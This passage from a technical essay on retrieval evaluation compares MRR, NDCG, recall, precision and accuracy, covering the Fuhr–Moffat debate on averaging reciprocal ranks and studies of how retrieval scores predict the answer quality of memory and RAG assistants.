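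Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) also counts every relevant record, and it can give more credit to the more relevant ones. It divides each record's relevance grade by log<sub>2</sub>(1 + rank), sums the results, and divides that total by the highest total any ordering could reach. With one relevant record, the score is 1 at rank 1, 0.63 at rank 2, 0.50 at rank 3 and 0.29 at rank 10, so it falls more slowly than reciprocal rank. On the clinic's queries, System A still leads, but only by 0.80 to 0.75. In *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, Moffat (2022) lists the ten ways to arrange two relevant documents in a list of five. NDCG and average precision give all ten arrangements different scores, while reciprocal rank gives them only four. Moffat objects to NDCG, as to recall, because dividing by the best possible total implies that users know how many relevant documents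 exist.

### Fuhr's objection

*Some Common Mistakes In IR Evaluation, And How They Can Be Avoided* (Fuhr, 2017) lists MRR first among ten bad practices. In its example of three queries, one system returns the first relevant document at ranks 1, 2 and 4, and another returns it at rank 2 every time. The first system has the higher MRR, 0.58 against 0.50, but its mean rank is worse, 2.33 against 2, so a searcher using it would read more documents in total.

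Fuhr objects mainly to the steps between scores. Moving the relevant document from rank 1 to rank 2 lowers the score by 0.5, and so does moving it from rank 2 to nowhere in the list. He credits this observation to a 1997 paper by researchers at AT&T. In his view, it shows that reciprocal ranks form only an ordinal scale, which puts results in order without measuring the distances between them. Averaging requires those distances, so he would allow only the median, which he admits would usually produce ties. On the clinic's queries, the median would also hide System A's two missing notes, because its median reciprocal rank is 1 and would still be 1 if both notes had come first.

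Fuhr raises the same objection to expected reciprocal rank (ERR), a version for graded relevance in which a searcher may stop at a partly relevant document. Suppose half of searchers stop at such a document and the rest continue to a fully relevant one. If the two documents are at ranks 1 and 5, ERR is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/5, or 0.60. If they are at ranks 2 and 3, it is 0.42. ERR therefore scores the first list higher, although the average searcher reads three documents in it and only two and a half in the second.

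His replacement for MRR is the plain average of the ranks, which he calls mean first relevant. A value of 2 means that searchers read twice as many documents as they would with an ideal system. A total miss has no rank, so the tester has to assign one, and that number can decide which system wins. If System A's two missing notes count as rank 11, just below the end of its ten-note lists, its mean rank is 3.0 and System B wins with 1.8. If they count as rank 4, System A wins with 1.6. At rank 5, the two systems tie.

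### The dispute over equal steps

Fuhr then worked with Ferrante and Ferro, two researchers at the University of Padua, to give the objection a theoretical basis in measurement theory, which concerns what kinds of arithmetic a set of numbers supports. In *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021), they require a conclusion to be "meaningful" in the technical sense that its truth or falsity does not change when one permissible set of numbers replaces another.

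Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022), in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"*, illustrate this with temperatures. Five readings average 10.4°C in Paris and 11.2°C in Rome. In Fahrenheit the averages are 50.7 and 52.2 degrees, so Paris is still colder. Both units are interval scales, on which equal differences have equal meaning, so converting between them doesn't change which average is higher. On an ordinal scale, the values can be replaced with any numbers that keep the same order, and doing so can change which average is higher. In Fuhr's three-query example, ranks and reciprocal ranks put single results in the same order, but their averages favour different systems.

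Ferrante and colleagues propose listing every result that a search could produce, sorting the results by score, and using each one's position in that order as its new score, so that the new scores are equally spaced. They tried this on six measures besides reciprocal rank, including precision, recall and NDCG, and found substantial changes in both the order of systems and the outcome of significance tests. On average, about a quarter of the decisions about whether two systems differed significantly changed.

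For reciprocal rank with lists of length k, each place down the list costs 1/k, and a total miss is one step worse than rank k. Applied to the clinic's ten queries, with different list lengths, the conversion gives:

| List length k | Score at ranks 1, 2 and 3 | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 1, 0.75, 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 1, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
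| 10 | 1, 0.90, 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

The winner changes with the list length, k, although neither system's results have changed. Scoring ranks in equal steps still requires the clinic to decide how bad a total miss is, and makes that decision depend on k, which a tester may have chosen for other reasons.

#### The replies

Moffat describes an earlier reply by the retrieval researcher Tetsuya Sakai, who in 2020 doubted the claim that reciprocal rank is not an interval scale. Sakai asked why a searcher could never feel that the drop from rank 1 to rank 2 is as bad as the drop from rank 2 to finding nothing. If searchers do feel that way, reciprocal rank accurately scores both drops as 0.5.

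Moffat makes the same point with a story about a search company. Its market research finds that users would pay 1 cent for a list whose first relevant document is at the top, 0.5 cents if it is second, 0.33 cents if it is third and 0.25 cents if it is fourth. In a sample of ten queries, the first relevant document is at the top for five, second for one, third for three and fourth for one. The company would earn 6.75 cents, or 0.675 cents per query. That figure is also the MRR, and few people would object to averaging revenue. Moffat concludes that any score may be averaged if its values correspond to how useful the results are to some group of users. A critic of MRR should then produce evidence about users, because uneven gaps between the possible scores are not enough to show that averaging is wrong.

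He also thinks mean rank fails this test. It penalizes a drop from rank 99 to rank 100 as much as a drop from rank 1 to rank 2, and few searchers would accept that the two are equally bad.

Ferrante and colleagues respond that equal spacing is part of the definition of an interval scale. Their formal condition is that whenever one difference is larger than another, some object must mark off the smaller difference inside the larger one. The gap between the scores for ranks 2 and 3 is 0.17. Marking off that gap below a perfect score would require a list with a reciprocal rank of 0.83, and no list has one. In their view, good reasons for choosing a set of numbers cannot make up for unequal spacing. They apply the rule even to Moffat's example of professors' pay, and conclude that the salaries cannot be averaged.

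Moffat (2023), in *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data*, made that conclusion his main argument. In his example, eight professors earn $700, $750, $850 or $1,000 a week, depending on their grade, and their average pay is $812.50. As he reads the equal-steps rule, this average would become legitimate if the university also offered salaries of $800, $900 and $950, even if nobody received them. He compares an average to the balance point of a beam, which exists wherever the weights sit. He agrees that an average professor or an average list of search results would be nonsense, but researchers average the scores, not the lists.

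Moffat reports that in November 2022 the organisers of ECIR, a European conference on information retrieval, asked senior reviewers to check papers against guidelines that questioned whether reciprocal ranks may be averaged. He wrote his essay partly for colleagues who felt that reviewers had treated them unfairly over this, though he is "not a great fan" of reciprocal rank himself and calls it a relatively blunt instrument.

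### What a tester should conclude

Ferrante and colleagues ask which arithmetic the possible results support, without considering what users want. Moffat asks how much each result is worth to a user. His argument about averaging is stronger because the salary example is hard to answer. Employers divide their wage bill by their headcount without first checking that the pay grades are evenly spaced. But meeting his condition requires showing that a record at rank 2 is worth half as much as one at rank 1, which people who report MRR seldom try to do.

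Ferrante and colleagues are right on the narrower point, which Moffat accepts, that changing the values assigned to each rank can change which system wins. They describe their conversion as a simple example of what might be done, and say that concern for robust conclusions should replace the question "should we average or not?" A tester can follow that advice without adopting equal steps.

Suppose the right note is worth 1 to the clinic at rank 1, a at rank 2, b at rank 3 and 0 if it is missing. System A then averages 0.8 and System B averages (4 + 4a + 2b)/10, so System A is ahead only if 2a + b is less than 2. MRR sets a = 1/2 and b = 1/3, which makes 2a + b about 1.33 and puts System A ahead. Those values may be about right for a clinician who reads the notes directly and gives up quickly. If the assistant instead passes five notes to a language model that uses them equally well in any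 order, a and b are both 1, so 2a + b is 3 and System B is ahead. The clinic can choose the values before it sees the results. If several reasonable-seeming choices favour different systems, it should report the disagreement.

### MRR in a study of an assistant's memory

*Structured Distillation for Personalized Agent Memory* (Lewis, 2026) used MRR as the main measure in a test on one software developer's 4,182 conversations with an AI coding assistant. A language model compressed each exchange from an average of 371 tokens to 38, and Lewis tested whether searches of the short versions could still find the right conversations. There were 201 queries, each returning up to ten results.

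Lewis chose MRR because the task, finding one specific past conversation, is similar to finding the passage that answers a question, and because MRR is the established measure for ranking passages. The best search of the full text scored 0.745, the best search of the compressed text 0.717, and the best combination of the two 0.759.

The first reason fits the user that MRR assumes, a person who remembers an earlier discussion and stops looking once it turns up. The relevance judgements fit that user less well. Five small language models graded each result from 0 to 3, and reciprocal rank was based on the position of the first result graded 3 ("perfectly relevant"). Across all searches, 45% of results received that grade, so an average list of ten contained four or five of them. A developer looking for one particular conversation might have to read past several of these to reach it. The graders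 also agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict.

Lewis also reports other measures, which show a larger loss further down the list. The best compressed search kept 96% of the full-text MRR but only 91% of the full-text NDCG@10, which counts all ten results. The two searches had similar MRRs but often succeeded on different queries. The best full-text search put a perfectly relevant result first for 122 queries and the best compressed search did so for 119, but only 77 of these queries were the same.

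Lewis interprets an MRR of 0.50 as a first relevant result at about position 2 on average. That is true of the harmonic mean rank, but a search that ranks the right conversation first for half the queries and never finds it for the other half also scores 0.50. The same ambiguity affects the full-text result of 0.745. The top result was relevant for 122 queries, and the other 79 contributed about 28 points of reciprocal rank. Those 79 could all have had a relevant result in the top ten, or 56 could have had one near rank 2 and the other 23 none. The MRR and the number of top-ranked successes are therefore consistent with anything from no total misses to about 23, or 11% of the queries. Reporting the number of targets never retrieved, as NIST did in 2001, would show how many there were.

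## When are ranking metrics preferable to accuracy?

Accuracy is the share of decisions a system gets right, so its meaning depends on which decisions a tester counts. In a retrieval test, these can be the search's label for each record (relevant or irrelevant), its choice of top record (accuracy@1), or the assistant's final answer. Ranking metrics such as Recall@k and MRR are almost always better than accuracy over record labels. They are better than accuracy@1 when the language model reads more than one record, and better than answer accuracy when a developer needs to know whether the search or the model failed.

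### Accuracy over record labels

A tester can treat a search system as a classifier that labels each document relevant by returning it or irrelevant by leaving it out. Accuracy is then the share of documents labeled correctly. *Evaluation in information retrieval* (2009), a textbook chapter, rejects this measure because normally more than 99.9% of documents are irrelevant to a query, so a system can score well by returning nothing.

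Suppose a store holds 10,000 records and only one answers the query:

| What the search returns | Wrong labels | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 99.99% | 0 |
| Ten records, including the relevant one | 9 | 99.91% | 1 |
| Ten irrelevant records | 11 | 99.89% | 0 |

Suppose only one of 10,000 records is relevant to a query. A search that returns ten records, including the relevant one, has lower accuracy than a search that returns nothing, because its nine irrelevant records count as mistakes. Its accuracy is only 0.02 percentage points higher than that of a search that returns ten irrelevant records. Recall is 100% for the list with the relevant record and 0% for the list without it, because recall ignores the thousands of irrelevant records that both searches left out.

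Recall has the opposite weakness, since a search that returns the whole store scores 1. The chapter therefore combines recall with precision in the F measure, their harmonic mean. If one document in 10,000 is relevant, returning everything gives an F measure of about 0.02%, whereas the ordinary average of precision and recall would be 50%. In a ranked search, the cutoff k also prevents a search from scoring well by returning everything, because only the first k records count.

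### Accuracy@1

Accuracy@1 avoids the imbalance because it counts queries instead of records, but it ignores everything below the first rank. System A therefore scores 0.8 and System B 0.4 in the clinic's test, even though only System B always ranks the right note in the top three. Accuracy@1 gives System B no credit for the six queries where it ranks the right note second or third, so they count the same as System A's two total misses.

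### Answer accuracy and the two-by-two diagnosis

Answer accuracy is closest to what users care about, but it doesn't separate the retriever's errors from the model's. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) distinguishes three points of failure. The search may miss the source text, the system may find it but leave it out of the final prompt, or the model may receive it and still answer wrongly.

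A tester can separate these faults by recording, for each query, whether the relevant record reached the model and whether the answer was right. If a question needs several records, retrieval counts as successful only if all of them reached the model.

| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant record reached the model | Search and model probably both worked | Suspect the model |
| Relevant record did not reach the model | Guesswork, prior knowledge or an unlabelled record | Suspect the search, or the step that builds the prompt |

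If the record is in the prompt and the answer is right, both components have usually succeeded, but the model may have been able to answer without the record. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey, sets two conditions for crediting retrieval: the model could not have answered correctly without the evidence, and the evidence changed its answer. A citation doesn't prove this, because a model can cite a passage for something it could have stated without it. The survey describes a test, CounterMem, that removes the retrieved evidence or supplies contradictory evidence, then checks whether the answer changes.

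A wrong answer when the prompt contains the needed record usually suggests a fault in the model. In one case from *SAGE* (2026), the model was asked for a man's current monthly income. It answered "unknown" even though the second-ranked record stated that his income had changed from $7,000 to $8,000, so a better search would not have helped. The tester should check the reference answer before blaming the model, though. Joren, Zhang and colleagues found in *Sufficient Context* (2024) that some apparent errors arose because the benchmark's answer conflicted with the source text.

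When an assistant answers correctly without the relevant record, answer accuracy counts a success that may not recur. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of the time answered correctly in 35–62% of cases where the retrieved text was insufficient. They think knowledge from training explains most of this. But some questions were yes-or-no or offered two options, so a guess would be right half the time. Sometimes the text gave part of the answer and the model inferred the rest.

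A model can't know a patient's history from its training, but it can guess. Suppose an assistant reports no penicillin allergy whenever its search finds no allergy note. It will be right about most patients and wrong about the allergic patients whose notes it missed. A right answer without retrieving the expected record can also mean that the annotators overlooked another record that contains the answer.

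When an answer is wrong and the relevant record was not retrieved, the search is the first thing to check, though the model is also at fault if it answered confidently without evidence. Another case in *SAGE* concerned a man whose health had changed from "Excellent" to "Poor". That update was not among the top ten records, but an older one, from "Good" to "Excellent", ranked fourth. Of 39 errors on questions about changed facts, 36 arose after the system had stored the relevant records but before they reached the model.

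Fixing the search may not fix a wrong answer. A tester can check by giving the model the relevant records directly, as *DyadMem* (2026), a test of assistants' long-term memory, does. A run with no records shows what the model can answer unaided. *URAG* (2026) splits its test questions by the result of such a run, which shows separately how often retrieval helps the model answer a question it otherwise couldn't and how often it causes an error on one the model could already answer.

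#### Why two averages cannot fill the table

The tester needs to record whether the search found the answer and whether the assistant answered correctly for every query, because the overall rates don't show how often the two happened together. In *RAG-X*, Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang (2026) tested assistants on 59 questions about clinical guidelines. Their best system answered 71% of the questions correctly (about 42), and its search found the answer for 57.6% (34). Between 8 and 25 of the correct answers were therefore given without the evidence.

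Sivakumar and colleagues report that 33.9% of the responses were "lucky guesses". They made this diagnosis by comparing the search result with how closely the response followed the retrieved text, as judged by a language model. The diagnosis doesn't depend on whether the response was correct, so 33.9% is not the share of correct answers that came from luck.

Answer accuracy can also be a poor guide to which records a system should delete. If the search never returns a record, deleting it changes no answers, so the record looks worthless even when a question depends on it. In *Causal Memory Policy*, Behnam and Wang (2026) found that this made it impossible to estimate the value of 54% of the required records on LongMemEval and 67% on LoCoMo.

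### Choosing a measure

The choice depends on how the assistant, or the person using it, will use the records.

| Use of the records | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Only the top record counts | The assistant opens the first matching file | Accuracy@1 |
| A reader goes down the list and stops at the first relevant record | A clinician looks for the latest X-ray report | MRR |
| The model reads k records and any relevant one will do | A blood group that appears in eight notes | Hit rate@k |
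| The model reads k records and needs every relevant one | A list of current medicines | Complete-evidence rate@k |
| The model reads k records and each relevant one adds something | A summary of a patient's sleep problems | Recall@k |
| Irrelevant records do harm | Notes about a patient with a similar name | Precision, alongside one of the other measures |

A small demonstration in *AuditKIT* (2026) shows how much the choice of metric can matter. It compared two keyword searches, BM25 and TF-IDF, on six questions that each needed two paragraphs as evidence. Each search returned three paragraphs per question. The searches tied on hit rate (0.83) and MRR (0.75), but recall was 0.75 for BM25 and 0.58 for TF-IDF, so BM25 must have found both paragraphs for four questions and TF-IDF for only two. BM25 therefore scored twice as high on the complete-evidence rate, which is the measure that fits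 the task, although six questions are too few to rank the searches.

Precision matters because a search can return every relevant record among many irrelevant ones. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Evaluation of LLM Memory Retrieval* (Flynt, 2026) tested memory systems on a store of 35 facts. A plain embedding search had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.09. For one query with two relevant records, the memory product Mem0 returned one of them and 17 irrelevant ones.

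How much extra records matter depends on what they contain. *Tail-Aware Adaptive-k* (2026) argues that missing evidence often does more damage than mildly noisy text, which is a reason to favour recall when the extra records are harmless. A note about a patient's pharmacy probably won't confuse a model that also has the allergy note. Another patient's allergy note might, but precision penalises both equally. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context*, report a case in which a question about what Monica chose at a market retrieved a description that fit the question but belonged to someone else. To measure this risk, testers should list the records that must not be retrieved and count how often the search returns one.

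A tester also learns little from precision if the search must always return the same number of records. If only one record is relevant and the search returns five, precision cannot exceed 0.2, however good the search is.

### When accuracy is the better measure

#### Exact lookups

Some searches have only one acceptable result. If a clinician enters a patient number and the assistant opens another patient's file, the result is wrong. That search would still score 0.5 under MRR if the right file ranked second, but it would score 0 under accuracy@1.

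The same all-or-nothing scoring works for lists. Flynt specifies which records each search must return and which it must not, and a search passes only if it meets every condition. The embedding search with perfect recall passed 11 of 77 single-query cases and none of the 43 that required an exact set of records. Flynt's system, Tenure, passed all 77, but Flynt also designed the test, so this is weak evidence of how Tenure would do elsewhere.

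#### Queries with no relevant record

When no note answers a query, as with the latex allergy, the assistant should say so. Recall is undefined for such a query. If the clinic added two such queries to its ten and scored them as 0, System B's Recall@5 would fall from 1.0 to 0.83, even though the search had missed nothing.

It is better to leave unanswerable questions out of the retrieval score and test the assistant's answers to them instead. *PERSIST* keeps them in its test of the whole assistant, and so does *AbstRAG* (2026), which counts declining to answer as correct. The natural measure is accuracy, the share of unanswerable questions that the assistant declines. An assistant that declines everything would score 100%, so the tester also needs to measure the share of answerable questions it declines. *DyadMem*, in which every question has an answer, calls declining such questions "over-abstention".

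Combining answerable and unanswerable questions in one accuracy figure brings back the problem of imbalance. According to *DeferMem* (2026), 30 of LongMemEval's 500 questions have false premises and test whether the assistant declines. An assistant that never declined could still score 94%.

The search itself can also abstain by returning nothing. Flynt included nine cases in which an empty result was correct. A system called Gbrain passed all nine, but its recall was only 0.17 on queries that needed records, so its empty results are not good evidence that it recognised unanswerable questions.

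Retrieved text can make a model less likely to decline to answer. In experiments by Joren and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figures were 100% and 18.6%. Some of this change is desirable, since the text often contained the answer, but all the models they tested often gave a wrong answer when the text was insufficient.

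Crediting every reasonable refusal is also a problem, because a model may be right to refuse after a failed search, but the user still gets no answer. In Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko's multi-hop test, a language model acting as judge accepted 67 of 108 responses, of which 32 were correct answers and 35 were refusals. With the same records but different instructions for the answering model, correct answers rose to 36 and accepted refusals fell to 24. The acceptance rate therefore fell from 62.0% to 55.6%, even though users would have received more correct answers. Reports should give correct answers and accepted refusals separately.

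#### Superseded records

If the clinic's testers had marked every dosing note as relevant to the blood-thinner query, not just the latest, a search that ranked an old note first would get perfect scores on accuracy@1, MRR and hit rate. Measuring answer accuracy would reveal that the final answer was wrong.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how often retrieval returns outdated information, using 468 facts that had changed, such as which team an athlete plays for. An embedding search ranked a current statement first for 46.4% of queries, an outdated one for 53.0% and one about a different fact for 0.6%. If the test had counted both current and outdated statements as relevant, accuracy@1 would have been 99.4%.

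Marking only the current record as relevant corrects that score, but recall is still unaffected by an outdated record retrieved beside the current one. When Murshed sorted the top two results by date, a current statement ranked first for 92.5% of queries, but the top five still contained both versions for 97.4%. Murshed calls this second share contamination@5. A search could lower contamination@5 by dropping the current record, so Murshed reports it with the share of queries whose top five include a current statement.

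An outdated record can do more harm than an unrelated one. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) asked two small models 74 questions, each with four numbered statements, and told them that higher-numbered statements were newer. Both models answered every question correctly when the statements were the latest fact and three unrelated ones. Replacing one unrelated statement with the outdated version of the fact reduced accuracy to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and every error repeated the outdated fact.

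The drop may differ in size in a clinic. The updates were invented, and the outdated facts often matched what the models had learned in training. One update named Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* in place of Pierre Beaumarchais, so the models may have returned the familiar name rather than the newer one.

Old records are sometimes the right ones to return. Wang and colleagues describe a user who asks how the timing of a diabetes medicine has changed, which the assistant can answer only from the superseded records. Annotators should therefore judge a record's relevance separately for each query, rather than label it outdated for every purpose.

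#### Judging the whole assistant

Users receive an answer, not a ranked list, so the final test of an assistant has to include answer accuracy. *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (2026) presents its measures of evidence recall and complete evidence as a complement to answer scores, not a replacement. Answer accuracy can also compare assistants that retrieve with those that don't, which produce no ranked list to score. On Sivakumar and colleagues' guideline questions, the model Llama-3.1-8B answered 35% correctly with no documents, 54% with the whole document in its prompt and 71% with retrieval.

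Testers must also say how they judged the answers. Cherif's "Answer Accuracy" measures the word overlap between the answer and the reference. Sivakumar and colleagues accept an answer that passes any one of four comparisons, one of which tests for similar meaning. Poikarayil and colleagues check whether the answer contains the reference text. Their check rejected "goalie" where the reference was "goaltender", and accepted the outdated answer "rugby union" because it contains "rugby". Doses of 5 mg and 50 mg differ by one character, so a clinic should not rely on text similarity to judge answers about medicines.

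A correct answer doesn't show which records the model read. Wang and colleagues point out that the assistant may have answered correctly after retrieving a record it had no right to use. A clinic that must keep each patient's notes separate therefore has to check the retrieved records as well as the answers.

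## How well do retrieval scores predict the quality of an assistant's answers?

Retrieval scores predict answer quality well when a tester compares search methods over the same records, gives the answering model about the same amount of text each time and averages over many questions. They are much less reliable for predicting whether the assistant will answer a particular question correctly. Scores can also improve while answers get worse if a change in the search gives the model more to read.

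### Recall beside answer accuracy

LongMemEval, the memory test by Wu and colleagues, includes marked evidence and a reference answer for each of its 500 questions, so a tester can compare recall with answer accuracy. Wu and colleagues made this comparison on histories of 500 sessions, preparing the search keys in several ways. In the results below, each record is one exchange, and GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, writes the answers.

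| Search key | Recall@5 (%) | Accuracy, top 5 (%) | Recall@10 (%) | Accuracy, top 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange plus extracted facts | 64.4 | 65.7 | 78.4 | 72.0 |
| Exchange alone | 58.2 | 61.5 | 69.2 | 67.0 |
| Extracted facts alone | 53.0 | 58.8 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| Exchange plus key phrases | 47.8 | 54.1 | 63.6 | 65.2 |
| Key phrases alone | 28.2 | 42.5 | 39.2 | 48.9 |

The five keys rank in the same order by recall as by accuracy at both cutoffs, so a developer who chose the key with the highest recall would also have got the most accurate answers. Accuracy varies less than recall. At k = 5, the best and worst keys are 36 points apart in recall and 23 points apart in accuracy.

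A developer can also raise recall by passing on more records, but the answers may not improve. The next table shows the results when Wu and colleagues went from five records to ten, using the text itself as the key.

| | Exchanges, top 5 → top 10 (%) | Sessions, top 5 → top 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 58.2 → 69.2 | 70.6 → 78.3 |
| Accuracy, GPT-4o | 61.5 → 67.0 | 67.0 → 67.6 |
| Accuracy, Llama 3.1 70B | 60.0 → 62.4 | 59.2 → 57.0 |
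| Accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 → 53.4 | 52.4 → 46.4 |

Retrieving whole sessions raised recall by almost eight points but lowered the smallest model's accuracy by six. Sessions are long, and that model's accuracy dropped sharply once the retrieved text exceeded about 3,000 tokens, while GPT-4o kept improving beyond 20,000.

Models still made errors when retrieval was perfect. When Wu and colleagues gave them only the sessions that contained the evidence, GPT-4o answered between 82.2% and 92.4% of questions correctly, depending on the format of the records and whether it took notes before answering. The best result for Llama 3.1 8B was 75.6%. Newer models probably make fewer of these errors, but the prompt alone changed GPT-4o's accuracy by about ten points, which is as large as many differences between search methods.

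*KITE* (2026) presents a memory system that turns each question into explicit search conditions, such as a person, a topic and a date range. To isolate the effect of the search, its developers ran four searches over one fixed store of memories and gave the answering model, GPT-4.1-mini, the same amount of text each time.

| Search | LoCoMo recall (%) | LoCoMo accuracy (%) | LongMemEval-S recall (%) | LongMemEval-S accuracy (%) |
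|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | 73.2 | 81.3 | 84.6 | 72.4 |
| Embedding | 78.1 | 85.4 | 90.5 | 76.9 |
| Keyword and embedding | 79.9 | 87.8 | 92.8 | 78.0 |
| Explicit conditions | 87.4 | 93.5 | 97.6 | 86.0 |

Recall again ranks the searches in the same order as accuracy, this time on two tests. But recall is lower than accuracy for every search on LoCoMo and higher for every search on LongMemEval-S (the version with shorter histories). LoCoMo's annotators often marked more turns than an answer needs, so the model can answer correctly without seeing them all. On LongMemEval-S, the developers measured recall over whole sessions, so a search can get credit for the right session without returning the sentence needed for the answer. A recall of 87% therefore doesn't limit accuracy to 87%, and a recall of 98% doesn't mean that the assistant has what it needs to answer 98% of the questions.

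In another experiment on LoCoMo, however, the version with higher recall was less accurate. Filing the memories under 12 fixed, broad topics gave a recall of 94.2% and an accuracy of 91.0%, while the finished system, with an average of 58 topics, had a recall of 87.4% and an accuracy of 93.5%. The broad topics also brought in more text, about 2,100 tokens per question instead of 1,600, and *KITE* suggests that loosely related memories made the answers harder to work out. An extreme case supports that explanation. The same model answered 86.0% of LongMemEval-S questions correctly from about 1,600 well-chosen tokens, but only 56.8% when its prompt contained the entire history of about 105,000 tokens, including every relevant session.

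### Where evidence disappears

A tester who measures recall only once cannot tell at which step the assistant lost a record. Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko followed the marked evidence for their 108 multi-hop questions through each step of EviCover, the method that splits a question into separate requirements:

| What happened to the full set of relevant turns | Questions |
|---|---|
| The searches never found it all | 45 |
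| The model that scores single turns dropped part of it | 3 |
| The choice of the final ten turns dropped part of it | 22 |
| All of it reached the answering model | 38 |

The searches found all the evidence for 63 questions, but the answering model received all of it for only 38. Choosing the best ten turns from the same scored candidates would have delivered all of it for 60. Scoring turns one at a time tends to favour several turns about the same aspect of a question, which leaves less room for the turn that supplies the missing evidence.

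EviCover's higher recall did not clearly improve the answers. Compared with the baseline, correct answers fell from 35 to 32 and accepted refusals rose from 31 to 35. The overall acceptance rate rose from 61.1% to 62.0%, but the 95% confidence interval for the change was −5.8 to +7.4 points, which is compatible with either a useful gain or a loss.

Bala (2026), in *Recall Is Not Enough*, examined the last step, in which a system fits the retrieved text into limited space in the prompt. The test used 500 questions from HotpotQA, most of which need facts from two Wikipedia articles, and gave a small model 160 tokens of evidence. The prompt no longer contained the words of the answer in 27% of the cases where the search had found every needed document, though a minority of these prompts gave the answer in other words. The model's answer matched the reference exactly in 50% of cases where the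 words were still there and 11% where they were not.

Recall@5 alone explained 8.5% of the variation in answer quality, measured by word overlap with the reference. Adding Bala's check raised that to 25.7%. A budget of 160 tokens is a fifth of one default passage in OpenAI's service, so most assistants will lose less at this step. The check also works best for short answers that the model can copy. But it takes little compute and measures what the model received.

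Information can also be lost before any search begins, because many memory products replace the original conversation with summaries, facts or linked notes. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six such systems with a plain search of the original conversations. The best plain search answered 78.0% of LongMemEval-S questions correctly, against 64.0% for the best memory system. On BEAM-100K, a test with 400 questions about 20 conversations, the figures were 56.2% and 53.9%.

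The result on LongMemEval-S depended heavily on the retriever. With an older embedding model, the same plain search scored 63.2% and came just behind the best memory system. On BEAM-100K, switching between the two embedding models made almost no difference.

Zhou and colleagues bypassed the search on BEAM-100K to find out whether the memory systems had lost information or merely failed to retrieve it. They traced each marked turn to the memories made from it and gave those memories to the answering model. With memories from four of the six systems, the model still did substantially worse than with the original turns, so those systems had probably dropped or distorted details when writing the memories. With memories from the other two, MemoryBank and A-Mem, it did almost as well as with the original turns, but the best accuracy of these two systems with a real search was 21 to 22 points lower.

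This test catches a fault that recall can miss. If a tester counts a summary as relevant because it comes from a marked turn, a search that returns the summary gets full credit even if the summary omits the dose the clinician asked about.

### How closely the standard measures track answers

In *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (2025), Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues measured how well the usual ranking metrics predict the quality of the answer to a given question. For each question, they drew ten random sets of five passages from the top 25 search results. Half of the sets contained at least one relevant passage. A model answered from each set, and the researchers ranked the sets with correct answers first, then refusals, then wrong answers. They compared this order with each metric's order using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated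 ones.

They repeated the test with six models on five collections of questions. Averaging their 30 results for each metric gives:

| Measure | Average correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDCG | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| MRR | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| Hit rate | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Precision | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| UDCG, their own measure | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Precision, which ignores the order of the passages, predicted answer quality better than both NDCG and MRR in all 30 comparisons. The researchers did not test recall, but it should do about as well as precision here. For a single question, Recall@5 and precision rank sets of five passages identically, because both rise with the number of relevant passages.

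These correlations are moderate, and the design favours all the metrics because an answer counted as correct only if its set contained a relevant passage. Half of the sets contained none, so their answers were marked wrong whatever the model wrote. The correlations are lower than the near-perfect agreement in the LongMemEval and LoCoMo tables because they concern single questions. Averaging over hundreds of questions largely cancels out the luck and peculiarities of each one.

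A retriever with a higher average score can still lead to worse answers on average. In *mmRAG* (2025), a test on text, tables and knowledge graphs, keyword search retrieved more accurately than an embedding model called GTE, but GTE's results led to better answers. *ANN Search* (2026) found that answer quality barely changed on three collections as recall varied between 0.4 and 1.0, but it defined recall as the share of the nearest vectors that a fast, approximate search finds. A search can miss many of the nearest vectors and still return relevant records, so this result is little evidence about Recall@k as a measure of relevant evidence.

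#### The position of a record

MRR assumes a searcher who reads results in order. A language model receives all k records at once, but their position can still affect how well it uses them. Trappolini and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on 500 questions, placing one relevant passage among irrelevant ones and moving it through the prompt. Accuracy was highest when the passage was near the beginning or end and lower when it was in the middle, whereas MRR and NDCG fell with each step down.

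The effect was much smaller in their random sets of passages. A version of their measure trained to give each position its own weight did barely better than one that ignored position. *Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025) likewise proposes a measure for language-model readers that gives no extra credit for a higher rank.

A record's rank in the search results may also differ from its position in the prompt. Wu and colleagues sorted the retrieved records by date before the model read them, so a record that the search ranked first could appear last. In such a system, rank affects only which records are included in the prompt.

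#### Distracting records

Trappolini and colleagues measured how badly an irrelevant passage, or distractor, misleads a model using the probability that the model would attempt an answer when given only that passage. They then gave six models one relevant passage and four distractors. Accuracy was 5 to 9 points lower with strong distractors than with weak ones. For Llama 3.3 70B, it fell from 90.3% to 83.5%. Recall, precision and MRR were the same in both conditions.

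Their measure, UDCG (utility and distraction-aware cumulative gain), uses the same probability for every passage. It counts in favour of the set if the passage is relevant and against it if not:

UDCG = S(P − N/3)

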